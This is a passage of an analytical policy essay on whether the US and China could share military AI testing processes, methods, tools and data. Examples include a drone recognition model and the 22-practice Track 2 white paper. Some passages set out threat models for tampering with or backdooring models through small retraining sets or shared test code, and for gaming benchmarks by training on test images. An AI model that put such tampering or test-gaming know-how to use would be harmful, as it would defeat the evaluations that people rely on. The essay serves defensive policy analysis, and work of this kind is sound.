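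Later checks can make a good briefing more effective. In Europe, states could compare what they had heard in Vienna with what they saw on the ground. The CSCE document required them to report their tanks, artillery and bridge-laying vehicles, which an army needs much more for advancing than for staying put. Inspectors could visit a unit at five days' notice. These checks had gaps too. In 1999, Germany asked Russia to explain a large exercise that simulated a NATO attack and allegedly involved up to 50,000 troops. SIPRI reports that Russia claimed the exercise was below the threshold for notification.

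AI testing is harder to observe than a tank division, and visitors to an airfield cannot see how many winter trials a system has had. They can, at least in the United States, follow budgets, public orders, audits and staff numbers. If American briefers said that independent testers examine every important system, a Chinese officer who had read the auditors' report could ask how the test office covers land warfare after losing most of its staff in that area. The United States could check Chinese answers in the same way only if China published comparable records, so American officials would have good reason to ask for them before the first briefing.

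## Development and testing processes, and unofficial talks about them

Level 2 covers the review stages between a system's design and its fielding, who signs off at each one, and which tests the system must repeat after an update. For the drone, a process description might specify that winter trials follow simulation and that a retrained model must repeat those trials.

### What a rival can work out from a process chart

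A process chart can still help an enemy, because it shows how fast an army can respond and how much risk it accepts. Suppose winter trials take eight weeks and the army has only one cold-weather range. An enemy that repaints its tanks in December can expect the new paint to work for at least eight weeks, plus the time developers need to retrain the model. The range can also fit only three trials into a 24-week winter. If the enemy has learned from parades and budget papers that nine systems need trials, it can infer that six will spend the winter in storage or in service with old test evidence.

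The army could leave out the most useful details and still describe the process.

| Detail on the chart | What a rival could infer | A less revealing version |
|---|---|---|
| Winter trials last eight weeks | How long a new disguise will work | No version reaches the troops before its trials end |
| A colonel can accept a false-alarm rate of up to 2%, and only a general can accept more | How many errors the army tolerates | Someone outside the project sets the limit, and only a more senior officer can raise it |
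| Retraining on fewer than 500 images requires only a test on stored pictures | How to slip tampered images into the model without triggering field trials | The kinds of change that trigger new trials, without the threshold |
| Twelve people approve every new version | Whom to hack or recruit, and roughly how many versions the army can approve in a year | The approvers do not report to the project manager |

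The versions on the right keep much of the reassurance, because a rival mainly wants to know whether someone independent can stop a release. They also don't reveal that the sender is slow. But they are harder to check. A rival could compare a claim about eight-week trials with satellite pictures of the range, but it would have little to compare with a promise to finish trials before fielding.

A process chart usually gives away little capability, although a well-designed process may help a rival field its own drones sooner. The risk grows when the sender also explains the technical work at each stage. Guest and Williams warn that a developer who describes in detail how it audits models for misuse may expose facts about the models' architecture or training data.

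### The Track 2 talks behind the 2024 white paper

In December 2024, a group of American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed a white paper with 22 practices for testing military AI. They had discussed and revised it for nearly two years, according to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). Earlier meetings in the series included academics and former officials, some from Russia, with military, diplomatic, intelligence, technical, corporate and legal backgrounds.

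The fullest public account of the talks is DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, from May 2024. That month, experts met in Thailand at about the same time as the official US and Chinese delegations met in Geneva. Its reporter interviewed two American participants: Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior official who asked to remain anonymous. The Americans hoped to use the Thailand meeting to finalise guidelines for testing military AI, so this was almost certainly the dialogue that produced the white paper seven months later.

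The talks began to cover AI in about 2018. When Shanahan joined around 2020, the participants were working on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. He recalled that the two sides misunderstood each other until both put their definitions in writing. For example, where Americans said "system", the Chinese might use a word that translates as "platform". Such a difference could affect when weapons are retested. If a rule requires new trials whenever the platform changes, an army that loads a new recognition model onto the same aircraft might conclude that the rule doesn't apply.

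The former official said that the Chinese experts preferred to start with broad principles, and that the group used scenarios to show why principles were not enough. In one tabletop exercise involving fictional countries, a weapon hit another country's plane and killed the pilot. The side that had fired tried to show that its algorithm had malfunctioned and the attack was unintended. Participants quickly saw that in a relationship as tense as the one between the United States and China, neither government would believe this. The official called the exercise "a big eye-opener for the Chinese" and said that a country could prove an accident only if it had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and transparency.

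Describing a good testing process beforehand might make a state less believable when it later says a shootdown was an accident. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 2% chance each year that the other side shoots down a plane by accident, and a 1% chance that it does so deliberately and calls it an accident. After a shootdown, the rival would put the probability of an accident at two in three. If the rival had already learned that the other side tests thoroughly, and had therefore lowered its estimate for an accidental shootdown to 0.5%, it would put that probability at one in three.

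The development and testing process also has to produce evidence that would help a rival tell a malfunction from an order. This could be a tamper-resistant record of which model version was running and what the operator told it to do. The rival would have more reason to trust these records after a shootdown if it already knew who kept them and how.

The two sides also argued about acceptable error rates. The former official remembered a Chinese official proposing a "75% safety level". When the Americans asked whether a 25% risk of an accident was acceptable, the Chinese official asked what the harm would be and suggested, "One dead American?" The former official thought this might have been a joke. This account is one side's memory of a remark in a closed meeting, so it is poor evidence of how much risk the Chinese army accepts.

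The percentage also means very little without a unit, such as per mission or per year. If 25% is the chance of an accident on each mission, a force that flies 1,000 missions a year should expect 250 accidents a year. If it is the chance that the whole force has an accident in a given year, the force should expect accidents in about one year out of four.

The participants made more progress on investigating serious incidents. The former official assumed that neither country would let the other's government lead an investigation into its military. China was unlikely to admit the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates civilian transport accidents in the United States. The experts therefore worked on standards for how a country should investigate an incident, such as a death or the loss of a tank or ship. They wanted each side to trust that investigators would find the cause,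 and that the other military would keep the system out of the field until it was fixed.

### Sorting the 22 practices by level

*AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation) contains the full wording of the practices, which is considerably more demanding than the summary CNAS published. The summary describes testing as "a continual process", which hardly any army would dispute. The full version calls for testing before and after a system is fielded, and again before every move to a different operational environment, until the system is retired. An army that followed this would have to retest a drone before sending it from farmland to snow.

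The table sorts the practices into levels by the kind of material each one mainly concerns. The experts did not use these levels, and some practices could move up or down by one. For example, the practice on simulation would belong with tools if a state shared its simulator.

| Level | Practices | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Principles and policy documents | 4 | Use of civilian standards; a role for the United Nations; possible binding rules; the precautionary principle |
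| 2. Development processes | 8 | Testing requirements from the start; continual testing; reporting of results; legal review; hazard checks before a move to new conditions; dialogue and training; incident investigation; public release of procedures |
| 3. Evaluation methods | 8 | Choice of methods and metrics; realistic conditions and fail-safes; simulation; human supervision; language models; tests of the whole system; catastrophic errors and red teams; performance after fielding |
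| 4. Software tools | 0 | None |
| 5. Data | 2 | Realistic test data; data management throughout a system's life |
| 6. Hands-on access | 0 | None |

Most of the white paper's practices are about how a state should test its own systems. Only three deal directly with what it should tell others. Under these, governments should share lessons from developing and fielding military AI, consider standards for what to disclose about serious incidents, and publish parts of their testing process. The two practices on data are about the quality of a state's own data, and neither calls for giving any of it to a rival. The white paper therefore supports exchanging processes much more clearly than exchanging tools, data or access.

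The experts' list of what states could publish, if national security allows, includes policy and doctrine, documentation standards, legal review procedures, and criteria for how rigorous a test must be and how severe an accident would be. Severity criteria might have helped in the argument about the 75% safety level, because each side would have had to define an accident before giving a percentage. The experts did not set an acceptable rate themselves. For generative AI in weapons and critical decision support, they wanted errors to stay "within negligible limits" and left each state to specify those limits.

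The practice on investigating incidents is similarly open-ended. It covers incidents during exercises as well as operations, and it identifies four matters for possible standards:

- which incidents require an investigation, and whether people from outside the country take part
- how investigators get access to secret information and protect it
- what the military must do to fix the problem
- how much it tells others

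The text doesn't answer any of these questions. Governments would probably find the question of outside investigators the hardest, given what the former official said about China and the United States.

Other practices are specific enough for a rival to ask useful questions about them. The practice on updates calls for a plan that sets out when and how a military may change a model in the field, including which changes small tactical units may make. A rival could ask whether a drone crew can load a new model without approval from a test team. The practices also single out systems that keep learning after fielding, because they may start to behave in ways that nobody has tested. A state could say whether it allows such learning without naming any of its systems.

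### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Another long-running Track 2 dialogue has put more work into vocabulary. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy started it in October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

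Each of the two teams wrote its own glossary instead of negotiating a single one. This makes sense if the aim is to find out what the other side means, because a compromise definition could hide a disagreement. Brookings (2024) published the American glossary in August of that year, then added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. The glossary uses definitions from US government publications where possible, but it has no official status.

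Some entries concern testing directly. Under the American definition, humans have meaningful control of a weapon only if its makers have designed and tested it to ensure that control is effective, and its operators have trained for the same purpose. If the two governments ever work out the details of the pledge Bessent described on human involvement in military decisions, this definition would give them a reason to discuss testing too.

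The entry on the AI lifecycle is less helpful. It lists testing as the third of five steps, before deployment, and ends with a "feedback loop with continuous training and updates". Taken literally, this sequence doesn't require anyone to test an updated model again. The American experts almost certainly did not mean this, but a Chinese reader could fairly ask which updates require new tests.

The Chinese papers from June 2026 differ on how far official talks should go. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, supports joint discussions of AI evaluation and safety testing, and wants to explore confidence-building measures for military AI. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the centre, thinks the governments should deepen the principles they already share on military issues "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation". Sun sees more room for joint work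 on civilian AI risks.

Sun's advice gives some reason to doubt the former American official's account. The official believed that the Chinese experts had come to see the value of discussing details, but two years later Sun, an expert at a leading Chinese institution, still advised the governments to stay with principles on military issues. Sun and the official could both be right, because an expert can find a technical discussion useful in a private meeting and still think that governments are not ready for one. The two dialogues may also have involved different Chinese experts.

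One of Sun's own suggestions would require the governments to discuss processes. It is to divide nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios into steps of deployment and decision-making, then look for the risks that AI adds at each step. To do this for real systems, both countries would have to describe who decides what, and when, for some of their most secret weapons. Track 2 experts could try it first on an invented country, as in the exercise with the dead pilot.

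Testing is only a small part of the Brookings–Tsinghua experts' discussions. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman draw on seven years of Track 2 talks to discuss concerns the United States and China share about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026) presents an American and a Chinese view on acceptable uses of AI in national security.

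### What experts can discuss without spreading secrets

Guest and Williams wrote their 2024 brief for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy to help organisers choose safer topics for talks on advanced AI. They particularly recommend comparing experience with assessing risks before release, testing models for dangerous abilities, and bringing in outside auditors and red teams. These practices come from a survey of experts, all apparently from Western institutions, so Chinese experts may know of good practices that the survey missed. Guest and Williams also think regulators could share their experience. China, for example, has mostly relied on one national AI regulator, while the United States has used several.

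The general rule in unofficial talks is to avoid non-public information about how particular AI systems work or what they can do. This leaves plenty to discuss about commercial AI, because companies publish their safety frameworks. Armies publish much less about their testing, so a strict version of the rule would exclude most of the drone's process chart. The white paper suggests that experts can work around this by agreeing on practices without describing any country's system.

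Among technical subjects, Guest and Williams favour multi-agent safety, which concerns how AI systems behave when they interact. In the 2010 "flash crash", interactions between fairly simple trading algorithms contributed to a sudden collapse in financial markets. Rival armies have a similar problem, because neither can test by itself how its drones will react to the other's. Guest and Williams think this research is unlikely to make individual systems more capable. But a method for keeping drones from interfering with each other could also help them work together as a swarm, which armies want. Sharing such research on military systems would therefore probably do more to help a rival's military capabilities than Guest and Williams suggest.

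It is also unclear whether revealing capabilities makes a race more dangerous. Guest and Williams cite a mathematical model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which it does. In a later model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, it does only if a small lead greatly improves a competitor's chance of developing the technology first. Both models rely on strong assumptions. This uncertainty is another reason for states that share their processes to leave timetables off the chart, because timetables show who is ahead.

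### Spies at the table, and officers who may never hear about it

One objection to Track 2 talks is that they give the other side's intelligence services easy access to people who know a lot about American defence. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop assumed that someone at every meeting had the job of collecting information on the Americans, but was not bothered. "We actually want to impart information," the official said, adding that an intelligence report might carry it to the Chinese government faster. Shanahan said he understood why many people were pessimistic about such talks, but thought they were worth trying "with my eyes wide open".

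The official's reply is convincing for information the Americans have decided to share, but it does not address accidental slips or a case raised by Guest and Williams, in which a participant deliberately reveals something sensitive to build trust. Their brief excludes the extra risk of espionage that comes from attending. Sending retired officials helps because they know fewer current secrets, but they may know less about how their armies test AI today.

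Americans hope to collect information too. In July 2026, Jeannette Chu, a former senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, defended the renewed official talks on AI. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, she said that talking shows Americans China's successes and failures. Without it, she argued, the United States would lose the ability to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This is a good argument for winning support for the talks in Washington, but it also gives Chinese security officers good reason to keep test engineers out of the talks.

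Another objection is that the talks may never influence the people who test Chinese weapons. Before the Thailand meeting, the American team met Pentagon officials responsible for policy and emerging technology, and planned to meet them again afterwards. One participant could say only that "you hope the same thing happens on the Chinese side". There is no public sign that a Chinese test unit has changed its procedures because of the talks.

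There is somewhat better evidence that the talks reach political leaders. A participant in Thailand thought that without Track 2 dialogues, AI would probably not have been among the results of the 2023 summit between Biden and Xi, because officials first had to become comfortable with a complicated subject. This is plausible, though participants naturally want to believe it. The Chinese state-linked account that previewed the official dialogue in 2026 had also consulted people from Track 2 talks. But helping to put a subject on a summit agenda doesn't show that the talks change how an army tests its drones.

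American policy has not followed the white paper either. The last of its 22 practices is for states to be guided by "caution, pause, and review" until they have more experience with military AI. Thirteen months after the paper, Hegseth wrote in his strategy memo that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment.

The talks may be worth having even if they rarely succeed, because a process description costs little to share. In the earlier invented example, sharing the chart cost the sender $3 million in leakage and exposure, and lowered the chance of a $10 billion accident by 0.2 percentage points, a benefit of $20 million. If the chart has a one-in-five chance of reaching people who act on it, the expected benefit is $4 million, which is still more than the cost. At one in ten, the expected benefit is $2 million, which is less than the cost.

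### The exchange of testing practices that officials planned

In his speech of 10 November 2026, Bessent predicted an exchange of "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The quotation comes from his prepared remarks, which the Treasury published, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

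Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange testing practices, and that they had already agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. The official Chinese report on the event, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), does not mention an exchange of testing practices. In it, Bessent describes the dialogue only as a way to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings.

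American officials had described a somewhat different aim in May. Bessent said then that the two countries were planning a protocol of good practice to stop "non-state bad actors" from misusing the strongest models, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. This suggests an exchange about controlling who can use a model. By November, the plan had expanded to include how developers test one, though neither version mentioned weapons.

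EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) describes the plan as a comparison of how the two countries review models before deployment. The comparison would mostly involve information at levels 2 and 3, such as when a developer must test, who reads the results and how testers score them. The topics that Guest and Williams recommend would suit this agenda better than the 22 military practices.

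Both governments also have reasons to limit what they share. Bessent said in May that keeping the American lead in AI was "of utmost importance", and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead. China has proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies. Its ministries said the controls would still allow normal international exchanges, but a description of a review process will probably be easier to get approved than code.

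Even a successful exchange on commercial models would leave out much of the testing that armies need. A company tests its language model before release, but the results no longer fully apply if an army then trains the model further on its own documents or connects it to a database of intelligence reports. The experts behind the 22 practices singled out both kinds of change for special attention. Officials could raise the problem without mentioning weapons by asking what any customer, such as a hospital or a bank, should retest after modifying a model.

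## Evaluation methods and software tools

The exchange Bessent predicted could cover evaluation methods (level 3) and perhaps software tools (level 4). A method is a set of instructions and a tool is code that carries them out, so an army can share either without sharing the images or flight records used in the tests.

Testers can measure robustness by making the input slightly worse and counting how many more errors the model makes. To check calibration, they collect the detections that the model scored at about 0.9 and see whether about 90% are right. The Air Force's missile detector would have failed this calibration check badly.

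Over-reliance is a crew's tendency to accept the machine's answer when it shouldn't. Testers can measure it by planting errors. Suppose they show a crew 100 images in which the software has drawn boxes around supposed tanks, but 10 of the boxes have deliberately been placed around tractors. If the crew approves 7 of those 10 boxes, but mistakes only 2 of the same tractors for tanks without the software, the software is making the crew more likely to misidentify tractors. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises testers to assess training on representative troops, not on engineers or "golden" crews.

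### A degradation test in four steps

Suppose testers want to know how much blur the drone's model can tolerate, because vibration shakes the camera.

1. They collect 1,000 images of tanks that developers did not use in training.
2. They choose a limit, here a miss rate of 20%.
3. They run the model on the unaltered images and record the share of tanks it misses.
4. They blur every image by a set amount, run the model again, and repeat with more blur until the miss rate passes the limit.

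The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Blur, in pixels | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks missed | 5% | 6% | 9% | 16% | 31% | 55% |

A straight line between the results for 3 and 4 pixels crosses the limit at about 3.3. The testers would probably write 3 pixels into the operating envelope, because with 1,000 images a measured rate of 16% could easily reflect a true rate of 14% or 18%. With a stricter limit of 10%, the model fails just past 2 pixels. Testers also have to count false alarms, since a model that labels every object a tank would miss no tanks.

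Blurring a sharp picture does not quite reproduce a picture from a shaking drone. The guidebook quotes a recommendation from the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, to explore thousands of cases in simulation and then check some of them in the real world. For the drone, the second step could be a few dozen flights with about 3 pixels of real blur.

### Which parts would betray a real drone

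An army could publish those four steps without revealing anything about its drone. The risk comes from the values it fills in.

| Part of the test | Generic version | Real value | What an enemy could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Blur, fog, snow, low light | Salt haze 30 metres above the sea | Where the army expects to fight |
| Sensor settings | Blank fields for focal length and pixel size | 50 millimetres and 4 micrometres | How far away the camera can make out a tank |
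| Steps | Equal increases in blur | Very small increases between 3 and 4 pixels | Roughly where the model starts to fail |
| Limit | "Choose a limit before the test" | 20% of tanks missed | How many tanks may get past an approved drone |

Even the sensor settings could help an enemy estimate the model's range. The width of ground that one pixel covers is the pixel size times the distance, divided by the focal length. With the values in the table, a pixel covers 4 centimetres at 500 metres, so a tank 7 metres long fills 175 pixels. If the enemy knows from its own experiments that such models need about 20 pixels, it can work out that its tanks are fairly safe beyond 4.4 kilometres.

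The Pentagon's guidebook similarly publishes a test method but not the limits for acceptable results. For models that sort data into groups, it recommends adding noise or errors to the data and comparing the new output with the old. It leaves the acceptable amount of change to be set for each application.

### What the Pentagon has released

The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) is a Pentagon programme that builds common software for testing AI models. Kitware, one of the companies that write the software, explains in *CDAO JATIC* that military programmes had each been developing their own test tools, which often did not work together. JATIC tests only models, not whole weapons, and it started with models that recognise objects in images, according to *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), a presentation from the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which ran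 the programme. The drone's recognition model is of this type.

Anyone can download several of the tools. Kitware's Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) performs the degradation test described above, including the gradual increases. Its documentation, NRTK (2026), dates version 1.0 to 30 April 2026 and lists settings for focal length, aperture and pixel size, which users enter themselves. According to OpenTeams, DataEval looks for patterns in a dataset that could teach a model a shortcut. It might have caught the tank pictures that all came from one desert exercise. HEART, a library from IBM, tests how well models withstand deliberate attacks. Testers can use such tools together through a shared interface called MAITE, according to NRTK's *JATIC Interoperability*.

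The programme also restricted access to its shared code site, which testers in 2024 could join only with an email address from the US government, the military or certain government-linked research centres. Kitware's *NAML 2026* (2026) announced that the company's staff would show a Navy workshop in March 2026 how NRTK performs on operational data, but in a restricted session, so a rival can get the tool without seeing those results.

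Much of the written guidance is public too. The test office that Hegseth later shrank issued the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on realistic trials of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The guidebook followed in February 2025, and the Department of Defense (2025) added one on autonomous systems that September. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* web page refers readers to the February guidebook for tests done during development, because formally approved policy is not yet available.

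The future of JATIC is less certain. On 13 November 2026, the Pentagon renamed the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) the Super Intelligence Office and said that existing programmes would continue (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). The old website offered JATIC and four testing frameworks as public resources (CDAO, *Testing and Evaluation*). The redesigned site no longer gives basic details of the office's priorities and structure (Vincent, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026). But NRTK is also in a public software library under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it, so people who already have it could keep using it even if JATIC closed.

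Any Chinese engineer can already download NRTK, so sharing it with China would leak nothing but also give it little of value. The two governments could still usefully exchange advice on using such tools, agree to use them in the same way, or share some of the material the Pentagon has withheld.

### When the receiver trains on the test

A test shows developers where their model is weak, and they use it to improve the model. The guidebook makes this point about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards. The reward is also the natural measure of performance, because "if a better metric were available, it would also constitute a better reward function". CDAO's presentation likewise calls testing critical feedback for deciding what data to collect and how to develop the model.

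Suppose a rival receives the blur test and finds that its own drone misses 31% of tanks at 4 pixels of blur. Its engineers blur thousands of their training images and retrain the model, and the miss rate falls to 12%. The rival can now scout in stronger winds, which is capability leakage even though the sender supplied no training technique or images.

The rival's engineers may instead train on the test images. The model then learns those 1,000 pictures and scores well without improving in the field, which misleads the rival's own commanders and anyone else who sees the score. *Adaptability of Computer Vision at the Tactical Edge* (2023) recommends keeping test images out of training. US guidance for civilian purchases goes further and tells agencies to evaluate AI with data that the vendor cannot access, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same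 mistakes*.

A test tool can improve a weapon even if nobody retrains the model. NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* lists designing better sensors as one of the toolkit's uses. A rival could simulate ten lenses and buy the cheapest one that keeps the miss rate below a set limit.

How much a shared test teaches a rival depends on how specialised it is. Kitware notes that developers already alter training images as a standard way to make models more robust, so a generic blur test would teach a competent rival very little. A test that scores models on finding tanks under a particular camouflage net would teach far more, because the rival may not have known such detection was possible.

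### What the choice of tests shows

The guidebook advises testers to model the threats to a system, identify the failures those threats could cause, and write test cases for them. It also suggests giving priority to unusual cases and to conditions with little training data. These are sensible ways to use limited time, but they mean that the list of tests shows which weaknesses worry the sender. If 40 of the drone's 100 tests involve heated decoys, an enemy will probably buy heated decoys. CDAO's *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022) warned that "adversaries will adapt to target system weaknesses", and a test list would help them find those weaknesses.

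Gaps in the list help an enemy too, because they show what the sender may never have thought of.

Armies could avoid both problems by sharing a long standard list of tests that covers every condition either side can think of. With software, the extra tests take a few hours of computing. Adding decoy conditions to field trials is much more expensive, because each one would need its own flights. An army could also share how it writes test cases but keep the cases secret, though the rival would have more trouble judging whether the testing is thorough.

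### Why a rival might prefer to write its own code

A rival's code has to run next to the model the receiver most wants to protect. The code could copy the model's results to a hidden file, or give wrong results only on certain images so that the receiver approves a faulty drone. Pakistani officials had a similar fear about American locks for their warheads.

Downloading NRTK from the public software library proves little about its origin or security. Its page there gives a checksum, a short code that lets users confirm they have the same file the developer uploaded. But version 1.1.0 has no provenance record to show where the file came from, and the library warns that it cannot guarantee the security of any package, according to NRTK. The toolkit is small enough for a team to read, but many of its functions need other packages, which the team would also have to check.

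A written method avoids most of this risk. An instruction such as "Blur each image by 3 pixels and count the missed tanks" can't contain a backdoor, and a competent engineer could turn it into a program in an afternoon. The sender may also prefer text, because code can include real settings that somebody forgot to delete.

However, two teams may interpret the same text differently. One might blur the image before shrinking it to the size the model needs and the other afterwards, which would give different miss rates. The sender could solve this by adding a few ordinary photographs and the blurred versions that a correct program should produce. The receiver would then write its own program and check that its output matches the blurred versions. This seems best for simple tests. Rewriting a program that simulates the physics of a camera could take months, so the receiver may prefer to inspect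 the supplied version and run it on a computer with no network connection.

### Shared benchmarks

A shared benchmark combines a method with a common set of test questions or images. *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that experts from several countries develop benchmarks for military AI, for example in systems that warn of a nuclear attack. Its author, Ian Reynolds, argues that rivals can cooperate on this because they all want such systems to work as expected. But he presents benchmarks partly as a way for the United States to lead in setting international standards, which is unlikely to appeal to China.

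For the drone, the two countries could build a benchmark from pictures of lorries and buses in snow. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), a similar civilian project, came with public code and data for testing models that help cars drive in winter. Bucknall and colleagues considered it fairly safe for rivals to write a benchmark together.

Deciding what each side should report is harder. If a state reports its full score, its rival learns how good the drone's model is. Reporting only "passed" reveals less, but the rival can't check which model took the test or whether anyone ran it. Reynolds expects verification to be a key issue, because states may hide systems that perform badly or decline to take part to avoid revealing their capabilities. A benchmark would therefore provide little reassurance on its own.

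If both sides hold the test images, each may be tempted to train its models on them. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards body, has announced an evaluation that grades models on exclusive data. Rivals could do the same if they agreed on who keeps the images.

A more modest use of a benchmark seems more promising. Testers in both countries could run the same method on an open commercial model that neither country uses in a weapon. If the Americans find that it misses 16% of lorries at 3 pixels of blur and the Chinese find 24%, at least one team has misread the instructions, and they can work out why their results differ. Sandia and VNIIA learned something similar when they tested each other's warhead monitors. The exercise would not show whether either army tests its own drones, but both sides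 would understand later claims about a "16% miss rate" in the same way.

### Do generic tools save enough?

Kitware says collecting representative test data is often "prohibitively expensive", and NRTK should reduce that cost. Kitware is describing its own product and gives no figure for the saving, so the estimate here is rough. The drone's 1,440 combinations of conditions consist of 30 pairs of terrain and vehicle, each under 48 mixes of weather, time of day and altitude. If software can imitate all 48 mixes, testers need real pictures for only the 30 pairs. Testing the model on 1,000 images for every combination takes 1.44 million runs, or 20 hours at 20 images a second.

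That is a big improvement on 432,000 flights, but the field trials are still slow. Even if the software's results let testers limit them to the ten most doubtful combinations, the trials would take 300 days at 300 flights per combination and ten flights a day.

With the original numbers in the model of two armies, an army that is certain its rival skips testing will test only if a tool shortens the trials by more than a third. For an army that puts the chance at 60%, a cut of just over 9% is enough. That is about 11 days of a four-month trial, which generic tools could plausibly save. Such tools would mainly change the decisions of armies already close to testing.

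Sharing the software would save little money. Kitware received $2.2 million for the second phase of its work on NRTK and a companion toolkit (Kitware 2024), and any major power could pay that for its own version. A shortage of people is probably a bigger obstacle, because even a free tool needs staff with time to run it. JATIC's planners named a lack of knowledge among the Pentagon's AI testers as a key problem, and wanted testers without AI expertise to reach "an ~80-90% solution". *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio 2026) reports GAO figures showing that the Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

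The saving is most convincing for updates. Each time developers retrain the drone's model, testers could run the 20-hour check, compare the old and new versions under every condition, and repeat range trials only for the conditions where the new version does worse. An army that now retests nothing after an update, because it can't run a full set of trials, could manage this smaller amount of testing.

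## Test data and simulation environments

Test data (level 5) consists of material such as aerial pictures of tanks and the records that go with them. A tool like NRTK can blur such a picture, but a crew first has to fly over a tank and take it. Combat simulators raise similar problems because their code would count as a tool, but the sensitive part is the data they contain.

### What a test dataset contains

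A vehicle's signature is the pattern a sensor picks up from it, such as the heat of its engine in an infrared picture or the echoes from its corners on radar. An army needs the signatures of enemy vehicles so that its drone can find them, and those of its own vehicles so that the drone doesn't report them as hostile. A full dataset would also include the details testers use to sort the drone's errors.

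| Contents | Example | What an enemy could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 3,000 pictures of enemy tanks and 2,000 of the army's own | How each tank looks to the drone |
| Labels | "Turret turned left, half hidden by trees" | Which differences the army can tell apart |
| Sensor settings | Focal length, height and viewing angle | How the drone flies and how far it sees |
| Places and times | Position and hour of every flight | Where and when the army tests |
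| Results | 140 missed tanks, 120 of them under trees | Where to hide |

Some pictures reveal how the army got them. If the army shares a close-up of a rival's newest tank, the rival learns that somebody came near enough to take it.

Results are often the most sensitive part, but old ones do reach the public. At MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Novak, Owirka and colleagues (1997), in *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP*, published a detailed record for a system that recognises vehicles on radar. It failed to identify one T-72 tank in 39 of 255 images, apparently because the tank carried fuel drums that the training vehicle lacked. Another T-72, without side skirts, went unidentified in only 4 of 251 images. When the team made the radar pictures coarser, from 0.3 metres to 1 metre, the share of correct answers fell from 93.9% to 45.4%. Developers need figures like these to improve a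 system, and an enemy could use them to hide from it. (Written accounts of how a failure happened raise further questions, which come up with incident reports.)

### What a combat simulator adds

A combat simulator lets testers fly the drone thousands of times against an imaginary opponent. It needs a sensor model, which gives the chance that the drone spots something under given conditions. Suppose the drone has a 20% chance of spotting a tank in each second of watching from 2 kilometres, and a 5% chance from 4 kilometres. If the chance in each second is independent of the others, the drone will spot the tank within ten seconds 89% of the time from 2 kilometres and 40% of the time from 4 kilometres. An enemy with these numbers can work out how long its tanks can safely stay in the open.

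The simulator also needs a threat model, which describes the capabilities of the opponent's weapons, such as the range of a jammer or the time a missile crew takes to aim. If the opponent is the rival receiving the simulator, the threat model shows what the sender knows about that rival. For example, if the file shows that the rival's radar has a blind spot directly overhead, the rival learns that the sender knows about it, and the rival can then fix it.

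Finally, the simulator contains tactics, or rules for how each side behaves. One rule might be that the drone flies home after 20 seconds without a radio link. An enemy who learned this rule would know how long to keep a jammer on.

Sharing a drone simulator without its source code can still reveal much about the drone's performance. A rival could run the program 1,000 times at each distance, count the detections and estimate the probability of detection to within about three percentage points. The sender could replace the real values with invented ones, but the simulator would then test an imaginary drone. That may still help both sides check that they understand a test in the same way.

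### Reading the files and training on them

The most direct way for a rival to use a shared dataset is to read it for details of how the equipment operates. In 2025, China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university, published radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. A drone took the images with synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along a flight path into a detailed picture, even at night or through cloud. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the flying heights, speed, radar frequencies and antenna strength, and reports that most flights took place between 8 pm and 2 am. These details are harmless and useful in a research project, but an enemy who had them for a drone in service would know when to look for it and which frequencies to jam.

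A rival could also train its own model on the data. The damage depends largely on whose vehicles are in the pictures. Pictures of the sender's tanks help the rival find those tanks. Pictures of the rival's own tanks are much less useful for finding the sender's, although the rival could study them to improve its camouflage. Pictures of a third country's tanks put that country at risk, even if nobody consulted its government.

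### Inferring the operating envelope

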